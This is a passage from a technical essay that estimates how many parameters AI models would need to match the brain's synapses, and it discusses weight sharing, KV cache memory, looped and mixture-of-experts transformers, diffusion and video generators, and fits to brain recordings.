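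Processing a sequence in parallel saves time but no parameters. A recurrent network also uses one set of weights at every step, and so does a transformer when it writes text one token at a time. The 2022 estimate listed both parallel prediction and weight sharing as advantages that brains can't match, but only weight sharing directly reduces a model's size. Parallel training might still reduce it indirectly, because it makes training on far more text practical, and a small model with more training can sometimes match a larger one with less.

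A brain can also reuse its synapses from one moment to the next, so a language model's parameter count shouldn't be multiplied by the length of its text. A person who reads 2,048 words doesn't need a separate set of synapses for each one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and reads up to 2,048 tokens, so multiplying the two would give about 360 trillion connections, which falls within the range of estimates for the synapses in a whole human brain only by coincidence.

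The same applies to hearing. Whisper's filters slide along time only, and the network treats the sound frequencies at each moment as separate channels with their own weights. The auditory cortex could therefore match nearly all of Whisper's weight sharing, so weight sharing probably explains little of the gap between parameter and synapse counts in hearing.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

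Because a transformer processes all positions at once, its number of layers limits how many successive steps it can take, however long the text. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out how this restricts the problems it can solve.

Their proof compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Any problem that such a transformer can solve can also be solved by threshold circuits of fixed depth whose number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰.

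If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, several problems lie outside the class, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given sentence. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later proved a similar limit for transformers with far more precise arithmetic than any practical system uses. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design that is equally easy to run in parallel has similar limits, though they call this speculative.

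The limits apply to exact solutions for long enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases. More importantly, the proof doesn't cover a model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. Current language models work this way on hard problems.

The limits affect size estimates in the opposite direction from weight sharing. A brain can send activity through the same synapses repeatedly before it responds, but a transformer that has to answer in one pass needs a separate layer, with its own parameters, for each successive step, unless its designers let it reuse layers. A synapse count could therefore understate the number of parameters an ordinary transformer would need. The theorem doesn't show by how much, because it concerns how a problem grows with its length, not how many parameters a given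 problem takes.

### Memory that parameter counts leave out

When a transformer writes text, each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Recalculating their keys and values every time would be wasteful, so the program stores them. This store, which engineers call the key-value cache, is the main part of a language model's activation memory. The number of stored values is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{context length}$$

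The factor of 2 is for keys and values. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains, and the context length is the number of tokens the model has read or written so far.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its key-value cache stores 73,728 numbers per token. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports this figure from the model's configuration file. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's maximum context as 128K, or 131,072 tokens. A full cache therefore holds about 9.7 billion numbers, more than the model's 8.19 billion parameters.

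| Model | Parameters | Cached values per token | Context length | Values in a full cache | Cached values per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 57,344 | 32,768 | 1.9 billion | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion | 73,728 | 131,072 | 9.7 billion | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.76 billion | 131,072 | 131,072 | 17.2 billion | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 163,840 | 128,000 | 21 billion | 0.30 |

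The ratio of cache size to model size depends heavily on context length. *CompKV* (2026) reports a native context of only 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-8B. At that length, the cache would hold 2.4 billion values, or about 30 percent of the parameter count. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the cache for a million tokens would take up 328 gigabytes in Llama-3-70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes.

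The size of the key-value cache also depends on design choices. In Llama-3-70B, groups of eight query heads share the same keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. DeepSeek-V3 stores keys and values in compressed form, which shrinks the cache by a factor of 57, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Cache size is therefore a poor guide to how much temporary memory a task requires.

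It isn't obvious what would play the role of the cache in a brain. One candidate is the continuing activity of neurons, but if each cached value needed one neuron, a full cache for Qwen3-8B would occupy 9.7 billion of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex, which is implausible. Temporary changes in the strength of synapses are a better candidate. At one synapse per value, the cache would occupy only about 0.006 percent of the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex.

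A parameter count leaves out the cache, but a synapse count includes any synapses that serve as temporary memory, so a fair comparison might add the number of cached values to the model's parameter count. For Qwen3-8B at its full context length, this would raise the total from 8.2 to 17.9 billion, a factor of about 2.2. It makes almost no difference for image models. The keys and values of the Base Vision Transformer come to 3.6 million numbers for an ordinary image, about 4 percent of its parameters, so activation memory cannot explain a gap of several orders of magnitude in vision.

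### Memory of a fixed size

Some recent models replace most of the growing cache with a memory of constant size. The simplest version of this method, linear attention, keeps a matrix S for each head. It updates the matrix at every token and reads it with the current query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the matrix has 16,384 entries no matter how long the text is. Each entry changes by the product of one number in the key and one in the value, which is similar to Hebbian learning. Linear attention therefore resembles a memory made of changing synapses more than a cache does. It is also a recurrent network, since each matrix depends on the previous one, but the updates are simple enough for a computer to process many tokens in parallel during training.

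Qwen3.6-27B uses an elaboration of this method, Gated DeltaNet, in 48 of its 64 layers. The other 16 use full attention with a growing cache. Calculated from the dimensions in *Minima-KV* (2026), the size of this cache is 4.3 billion values at 131,072 tokens, or about 0.16 per parameter. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would be four times as large. The newer Qwen3.8-27B keeps the same division of layers, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026), and can read 262,000 tokens.

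A fixed memory doesn't necessarily make a model worse. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test model that mixed linear and full attention and dropped the usual signals for word position. This model needed about 83 percent as much training text as the design with only full attention to reach the same prediction error.

The company MiniMax came to a less favourable conclusion. Its earlier model, which combined linear and full attention, seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the company therefore returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax also tested a design in which some layers could see only nearby tokens. On a task of finding the most common words in a text, this design and full attention both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000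 tokens this design scored 72 and full attention scored 90.

All of these designs share weights across positions, so the choice between them has little effect on the parameter count and mainly affects memory and speed. The MiniMax results suggest that an exact record of earlier words matters most in very long texts, which people can't recall word for word.

### How much context human readers use

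Researchers can use reading times to estimate how much of a text people keep available. Readers tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Researchers measure predictability with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The better a model's surprisal predicts reading times, the more its predictions presumably resemble those of human readers.

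Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, restricted how many preceding words a model could use and compared its surprisal with eye-tracking data in English and Japanese. Surprisal from the largest version of the language model GPT-2 improved the prediction of English reading times by about a third more when the model could use only the one preceding word than when it could use the whole sentence so far. For the smallest version, the advantage was only about a tenth. Short contexts also gave better predictions for Japanese.

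But the longest context in this study went back only to the beginning of the sentence. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 with contexts of 1 to 1,023 tokens on four English collections. The fit to reading times usually first peaked at 2 to 4 tokens, worsened, then improved again beyond about 20. The best overall fit came at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, so a very short memory looks realistic only when compared with contexts limited to a single sentence.

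Kajikawa and colleagues then tested why distant words help. In the text that GPT-2 used as context, they replaced recurring people and things with pronouns, which made it unclear who or what each sentence was about. With the longest contexts, this reduced the predictive value of surprisal by 17 to 42 percent, depending on the collection and the measure of reading time. Replacing people and things that appeared only once generally reduced it less. Readers seem to keep track of who and what a text is about over hundreds of words, but they may not store each word.

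Building a memory limit into the model has had mixed results. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained transformers with and without fading memory on a realistic amount of text for a child. Fading memory improved the models' grasp of language but made their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of limit and found that the ones based on the content of the intervening words fitted human reading best. A simple cut-off after a fixed number of words is probably too crude a model of human memory.

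If a reader's usable context is equivalent to about 1,000 tokens, the matching cache in Qwen3-8B would hold 74 million values, equal to 0.9 percent of the model's parameter count. The true equivalent could be larger, because GPT-2 can't use more than about 1,000 tokens and most of the texts were no longer than that. People also remember the plot of a novel for years, but presumably through lasting changes to their synapses, which a synapse count already includes.

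## Looped, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

A looped transformer saves parameters by running some of its layers several times, so it shares weights across depth as well as across positions. Diffusion models, which generate images, also reuse one network many times. Mixture-of-experts models instead leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. Parameter counts are therefore hard to compare even between artificial networks.

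### Running the same layers again

*DeepLoop* (2026) defines the effective depth of a model that stores K layers and runs the whole stack R times as K × R. A stack of 24 layers that runs four times therefore has an effective depth of 96 layers. Looping goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeated a single layer.

Many recent designs loop only the middle layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model called Huginn that works like this:

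$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Two opening layers, P, turn the text x into lists of numbers e. Starting from a random state $s_0$, a block of four layers, R, then updates the state r times. Two closing layers, C, turn the final state into a prediction p. The block receives e on every pass. A similar model failed to learn when Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) removed this input in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth*.

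Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are in the looped block. With 32 passes, its eight stored layers become 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. If every pass had its own weights, the model would need 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters, about 14 times as many. That figure doesn't include the reuse of each weight across the positions of a text.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn solved none with one pass and 42 percent with 32 passes. A 2024 version of OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice the parameters, solved 29 percent. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Huginn scored 31 percent and OLMo-7B scored 50 percent. Huginn was trained on less than a third as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. Still, its results were far below what one would expect of a good model with 50 billion parameters.

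*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger results for two models called Ouro, which run all their layers four times. The table compares them with ordinary models from the Qwen3 family. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH500 contains competition math problems.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters if every pass had its own | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH500 |
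|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 62.5 | 53.5 | 70.3 | 25.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | about 5 billion | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | about 10 billion | 74.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 62.3 |

By these scores, each Ouro model roughly matches an ordinary model three times its size. But the later stages of Ouro's training concentrated on mathematics, code and worked answers, which could raise several of these scores even without looping. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training looped and ordinary models on the same text. Their looped model with 1.3 billion parameters beat an ordinary one of the same size and reached up to 87.5 percent of the quality of one twice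 as large.

### What one extra pass is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the value of a pass directly. They trained 116 small language models, all of which ran 20 layers for each token. The ordinary ones stored all 20 layers. The looped ones stored two opening layers, two closing layers and a middle block of eight, four or two layers, which they ran two, four or eight times. The following formula fitted the results closely:

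$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

L is the model's prediction error, D is the number of training tokens and r is the number of passes. $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once per token, and $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the looped block. The other letters are constants. φ measures how much running a block again helps, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as adding a new block. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

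A block that runs four times is therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, ordinary blocks. The table applies the formula to each design.

| Passes | Layers in the block | Ordinary layers the block is worth | Ordinary layers gained per extra pass | Stored parameters, relative to the 20-layer model | Equivalent parameters, relative to the 20-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 61% | 75% |
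| 4 | 4 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 41% | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 31% | 46% |

With a four-layer block, each extra pass takes as much computation as four new layers but is worth only about 1.2 of them. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matches an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. The same formula gives Ouro 1.4B an equivalent size of about 2.6 billion parameters, not 4 billion. Ouro's training data may explain some of the difference. The choice of tests may also contribute, since φ measures general text prediction.

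The exponent φ also depends on the model's design. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 by adding parallel streams of information between passes, which makes each of three extra passes worth about half a block. They did not add these streams to the ordinary models, so 0.65 may be somewhat too high. Skipping the early passes when calculating corrections to the weights, a common shortcut, lowered φ to 0.38.

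More passes bring diminishing returns. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) added loops to models pretrained without them. A looped model with 4 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 8 billion on average, but the gains levelled off beyond five loops. Using more passes than in training can reduce performance. Ouro 1.4B scored 41 percent on MMLU with one pass, 67 percent with four and 64 percent with eight.

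Looped models also generate text more slowly than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, because every token has to go through all the passes in order (Liu, 2026, *LoopD*).

### Facts and reasoning

Looping a model's layers gives it more chances to use the facts it has stored, but doesn't help it store more. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to memorise invented biographies, and networks of the same size learned about the same amount whether they ran their layers once or four times.

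The same researchers got a very different result on an arithmetic task. The networks had to work out long expressions, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after division by 23 without writing down any intermediate steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Layers stored | Layers run | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
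| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| Looped | 2 | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| Looped | 3 | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Looped | 6 | 12 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

On this task, repeating layers worked better than adding new ones. The task requires applying the same few rules repeatedly, so a shared layer can learn them once, while an ordinary network has to learn them separately at several depths. Convolution has the same kind of advantage across positions in an image.

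Language tasks fall between these extremes. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of depth. On simple reasoning exercises, adding depth by looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding it with new layers. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found that looping mainly helped with mathematics, while extra stored memory helped recover performance on commonsense questions.

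Schwethelm and colleagues found that ordinary models answered factual questions best at every training budget. But φ was 0.58 for these questions and 0.71 for questions about a supplied passage, both higher than for general text prediction. The higher φ for factual questions doesn't necessarily contradict the biography experiment, because answering a trivia question also requires understanding it. Their results on mathematics and simple reasoning were too noisy to give an exponent.

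### A network with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), is an extreme case. It is a two-layer network trained to solve puzzles by repeatedly revising a proposed answer. Each revision runs the equivalent of 42 layers, and the network makes up to 16 revisions, for an effective depth of up to 672 layers.

With 7 million parameters, the network solved 85 percent of a set of difficult mazes and 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 16 percent on ARC-AGI-1. A 5-million-parameter version of the network without attention solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of stored layers and halved the number of repetitions, its score fell to 80 percent, probably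 because the larger network overfitted its 1,000 training puzzles.

But this network can solve only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, whereas DeepSeek R1 can also write essays and programs. Large models have also improved greatly. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark.

The figure of 7 million also excludes the lists of numbers learned for individual puzzles. For ARC-AGI, the program made up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and learned a separate list for each version. If each list has 512 numbers, the width of the network, then the lists for 800 puzzles contain up to about 410 million numbers. The network uses only one list at a time, but training adjusts them all, so they are parameters by the usual definition.

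### Recurrent circuits in the visual cortex

A brain can loop as well. Neurons in the visual cortex send signals to their neighbours and back to earlier areas, so activity can pass through the same synapses several times before an animal responds. Write $h_t$ for the activity of a circuit at step t, x for its input, and f for the response curve of its neurons:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x)$$

After four steps, the circuit has done the same calculation as a network with four layers that share the weights W and U. If W contains a million synapses, the four layers would have 4 million recurrent connections, but the brain needs only a million because it reuses the same synapses at each step.

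Liao and Poggio noted this equivalence in 2016 and showed that residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, can still perform well when their layers share weights. In 2019, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues built CORnet-S, a compact recurrent network with four parts that correspond to four visual areas of the primate brain. It runs some of these parts two or four times and labels about 73 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the accuracy of much deeper ordinary networks.

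Recordings suggest that animals use this recurrence. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues showed monkeys photographs that primates recognise easily but that the feedforward networks of the time often got wrong. Signals identifying the object appeared in the inferotemporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these photographs than for ones the networks got right. The delay fits the idea that the harder images need extra processing, though it doesn't show how many times each synapse was used.

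Time limits how much a brain can save this way. At roughly 100 steps per second, a person who recognises an object in 150 milliseconds has time for about 15 steps, and the signal needs several to get through the visual areas once. That seems to leave time for a few passes per circuit, but not 32. For slower tasks, such as planning a route or solving a puzzle, a brain could loop many more times.

Correcting for loops lowers the number of connections a brain would need, while correcting for weight sharing across an image raises it. The earlier comparison used a ResNet-50 with a million-position image, which has 80 billion connections when weights are not shared, and found 190 to 630 synapses in the visual cortex for each connection. If a brain could replace every four layers with one circuit that runs four times, it would need only 20 billion connections, and the unexplained gap would grow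 to a factor of 750 to 2,500. That is the most four passes could save, because useful layers usually differ from one another. If four passes are worth only 1.9 layers, as in the language models, the gap would be 350 to 1,200. No one has measured the equivalent figure for the visual cortex, so this saving of about a factor of two is only a rough guess.

### Diffusion models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also reuse a network over time. The program starts with random noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. Stable Diffusion typically takes about 50 steps. Its main network has about 860 million parameters, so a separate copy for each step would bring the total to about 43 billion.

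Diffusion and looping are closely related, and Geiping and colleagues tried to make their looped language model more like a diffusion model. Adding noise at each pass did not help. Giving the looped block the pass number as an input, as is usual in diffusion models, prevented the model from working with more passes than it had trained on.

One explanation suggested in 2023 for the small size of image models was that these repeated steps save parameters. If so, a network that generates an image in one pass might need at least ten times as many parameters to do equally well. We can now check this against several one-pass generators. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better. The first three generators in the table make images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the last two make them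 from written descriptions, so scores are comparable only within each group.

| Generator | Parameters | Steps per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer (2022) | 675 million | 250 | 2.27 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 (2025) | 676 million | 1 | 3.43 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | 166 million | 1 | 2.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 0.9 billion | about 50 | 9.62 |
| GigaGAN (2023) | 1.0 billion | 1 | 9.09 |

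The one-step generators are about the same size as the diffusion models or smaller, not ten times larger. MeanFlow has almost exactly the same size and basic design as DiT but produces somewhat lower-quality images, while GigaGAN slightly outscores Stable Diffusion at about the same size. StyleGAN-XL matches DiT with a quarter of the parameters, but that comparison is less reliable because its training used image-recognition networks similar to the one used to calculate FID. FID is also a crude measure that can miss errors people would notice immediately.

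Distillation, in which a one-step network learns to imitate a many-step diffusion model, gives more direct evidence. In 2024, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues trained one-step networks that were the same size as the original models and had better FID scores. Training required the many-step model, but the resulting skill fit in a network no larger than the one used for a single step.

Repeated steps therefore seem to make image generation easier to learn without saving many parameters. They also can't explain why image-labelling networks are so small, because those make only one pass. Diffusion probably contributes little to the gap between image models and the visual cortex.

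### Mixture-of-experts models

Unlike looped models, which use each parameter several times per token, mixture-of-experts models leave most of their parameters unused on each token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many alternative sets of the matrices that process each token after the attention step. Each set is called an expert. A small network called a router scores each expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their results.

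A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which includes every parameter, and an active count, which includes only those that process a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is named for its total of about 30 billion parameters and its active count of about 3 billion. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts with 4.7 million parameters each and runs eight of them per token.

| Part of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Total parameters | Active parameters |
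|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29.0 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Attention, word tables and the rest | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Whole model | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

To compare it with an ordinary model, which researchers call dense, we need to know how large a dense model would have to be to perform equally well. In 2022, Clark and colleagues derived a scaling law for this in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. In simplified form, the prediction error L of a model with E experts depends on N, the size of the dense model to which the experts are added:

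$$\log L = a \log N + b \log E + c \log N \log E + d$$

A dense model has E = 1, so the terms with log E disappear. Setting the two errors equal gives the equivalent dense size:

$$N_{\text{dense}} = N \times E^{(b + c \log N)/a}$$

In the fitted law, a and b are negative and c is positive, so the exponent shrinks as N grows. Clark and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same amount of text, predicted that experts would stop helping at about 900 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found in 2024 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale when larger models also train on more text and use smaller experts.

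A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent dense size of a mixture-of-experts model as the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that gives √(30.5 × 3.3), or about 10 billion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* implies a higher figure of about 17 billion, because it found that Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with about five times as many active parameters. In 2025, Tian and colleagues found that a model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, about seven times as many, after both were trained on the same trillion tokens.

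Looping and experts can be combined, but this complicates the conversion. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a single law to model size, training data, number of passes and the share of idle experts. *SMELT* (2026) found that a small looped model of this kind worked best when it stored 12 layers and ran 18, while the version without loops worked best with 12. In larger models, the benefit of extra passes fades quickly. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to routers that choose the same experts on every pass. The paper proposes giving each pass its own router so that the model uses more of its parameters.

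A synapse count resembles a model's total parameter count because it includes synapses that are inactive at the moment. The total is therefore better for comparing how much a network can store, while the active count is better for comparing how much of it is used for each token. Judging ability by the total would make Qwen3-30B-A3B look two or three times too large, and judging it by the active count would make it look three to five times too small. These errors matter for comparisons between language models and the brain, but they are much smaller than the factor of thousands by which weight sharing across an image can change a count.

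## Video models and what still images leave out

The gaps calculated so far are between the visual cortex and networks that label or generate still images. The cortex also has to process motion, so part of its extra size could reflect a harder task. In 2022, when video models were still poor, the person who made the visual cortex estimate thought that mastering video might take several more orders of magnitude of parameters. In 2023 the guess was one or two. Video models have improved greatly since then, and the makers of several have published their sizes, so we can now check that guess.

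### The rest of vision

A network can detect motion only by comparing the same part of a scene at different moments. The example layer from earlier, with filters covering 3 by 3 positions and 64 channels, has 36,864 weights. If its filters also covered three successive moments, it would have 110,592.

Judging depth with two eyes works in a similar way. The eyes are about six centimetres apart, so the image of a nearby object falls on slightly different places in the two retinas, and the visual system can use the difference to work out the object's distance. Giving the layer signals from both eyes doubles its weights to 221,184, six times the original number. The layer would probably also need more channels to represent many directions, speeds and depths. Doubling both the input and output channels would bring the total to 24 times the original. Later layers might need a smaller increase,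 because the signals they receive already combine information from both eyes and several moments.

Each jump of the eyes also shifts the whole image across the retina. The brain has to distinguish this shift from movement in the world and keep track of objects that have gone out of sight. Vision also guides action. To pick up a cup, a person needs to know its position, size and orientation. A network that labels images can discard this information once it has recognised the cup.

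These abilities don't each need a separate visual system, since the same early filters can serve several of them.

### The size of video generators

Most video generators are diffusion models that remove noise from a whole clip instead of a single picture. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 makes clips of up to five seconds. According to *Mixture of Video Experts*, the model has 27 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion at a time, because it has separate networks for noisier and less noisy inputs. MiniMax describes its H3 generator as a dense model with 33 billion parameters. About 13 billion of these are in a type of branch that usually adjusts the layers to the current noise-removal step, so they may hold little visual knowledge.

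The largest models in the table come from Sand.ai. *MAGI-2 Preview* has open weights and makes ten-second clips with sound. Its successor, announced in *MAGI-2* (2026), makes 30-second clips in high definition. Sand.ai has promised to release the successor's weights too, but had not done so at launch. The last column of the table uses the anatomical estimate of 15 to 50 trillion synapses in the visual cortex.

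| Generator | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Synapses in visual cortex per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (still images) | 2022 | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 17,000–56,000 |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | 27 billion | 14 billion | 560–1,900 |
| MiniMax H3 | August 2026 | 33 billion | 33 billion | 450–1,500 |
| MAGI-2 Preview | August 2026 | 114 billion | 6 billion | 130–440 |
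| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 480 billion | 28 billion | 30–100 |

Wan 2.2 and H3 have 30 to 40 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion. MAGI-2 has over 500 times as many, but only about 30 times as many are active. The guess of one or two orders of magnitude therefore looks reasonable.

Some of this growth is unrelated to video, though. HunyuanImage 3.0, a still-image generator that Tencent released in 2025, has about 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Several of the video models also produce speech and music.

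Size seems to help. On Artificial Analysis, a site that tests AI models, MAGI-2 scored an average of 152 Elo points higher than its preview version, which means viewers would prefer its clips about 70 percent of the time. But Sand.ai also tripled the training data, so we can't attribute the whole gain to size. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) reported in *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* that MAGI-2 ranked first in the world at animating a still image, ahead of ByteDance's closed model Seedance 2.5.

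Several other leading generators are missing from the table because their makers do not seem to have published parameter counts. They include Seedance 2.5, OpenAI's Sora 2, and Google's Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of scientific knowledge in generated videos, lists Gemini Omni Flash as available only through Google's programming interface.

Weight sharing affects the comparison for these models much more than their growth in size does. Wan 2.2, an open video generator, divides each frame of 1280 by 720 pixels into 3,600 patches and applies its weights to all of them. With 14 billion active parameters, it would need about 50 trillion connections to process one moment of video without weight sharing, or slightly fewer because some weights process only the written description. That is about as many as the highest estimate for the visual cortex. A frame of this size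 has about 920,000 pixels, close to the million positions in the earlier comparisons. The calculation counts only one moment of the clip because a brain can reuse its synapses over time.

This match is partly luck, because Wan 2.2 and the brain do different tasks. Generating a sharp frame may require capacity that seeing one doesn't, and the brain also controls eyes and hands, which Wan 2.2 doesn't.

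### Where people still do better

Convincing clips can still get physical events wrong. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores generated clips with questions about the objects, actions and physics they should show. Sora 2 scored 0.95 on objects, 0.75 on actions and 0.69 on physics, while Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both did much better overall than the open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B, but we don't know how large Sora 2 and Veo 3 are, so we can't tell whether additional parameters were the reason. The physics scores are also rough, since even when people answered the questions, the results had a correlation of only 0.57 with human ratings of the same clips. People can't be scored the same way, because no one can record what they imagine.

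Models that answer questions about videos are easier to compare with people. In *SOMA*, Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and 37 models could follow the movements of someone wearing a camera. They used 1,632 multiple-choice questions, such as which hand did something or how often a movement occurred. Five people averaged 68.5 percent, while the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 50.0 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent.

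The gap was largest for counting repetitions, where people were 45 points ahead of the best model for that task. They were about 25 points ahead at describing how two hands work together. The best model was 10 points ahead of people at predicting the next action, but the video doesn't show the answer to that task.

The models saw only 16 frames per clip, or about one every two seconds, but this seems to have hurt their counting very little. When Tashkovska and colleagues gave nine models up to 64 frames, the extra frames added at most half a point on average. The choice of questions probably favored people a little more than the frame limit did, because the researchers had removed questions that at least two of four models could answer without the video.

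Larger models generally did better. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose by 17.8 points between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters, or about 12 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, Qwen3.6-27B would need to be about 40 times larger, or roughly a trillion parameters, to match people. I would not put much weight on this figure.

 

The InternVL3.5 family gained only 8.1 points between 1 billion and 38 billion parameters, and its scores did not rise steadily. Most of the parameters in such models process language. MiniMax-M3, which can process videos up to 30 minutes long, has 428 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026). But NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page describes its visual part as a separate transformer with 32 layers. The Huge Vision Transformer also has 32 layers, with only 632 million parameters.

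High scores on video tests can be misleading too. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 of these tests in *Video-Index*. On 35 of them, models that never saw a frame came within five percentage points of a model that watched the video, or beat it. They also shuffled the frames on 51 tests, and models typically kept 96 percent of their accuracy. A small model can therefore do well on many video tests without perceiving motion, so its score isn't evidence that perceiving motion takes few parameters.

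### Larger models and brain recordings

If the visual cortex were just a bigger image model, larger image models should resemble it more closely. To test this, researchers show the same pictures to a model and an animal, then use activity in one of the model's layers to predict the animal's recorded brain responses. A score of 1 means the predictions are as accurate as the recordings' reliability allows.

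Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, did this with over 600 models and recordings from four areas of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas most involved in recognising objects. They also measured how closely the models' mistakes matched those of primates. Two formulas describe the results:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

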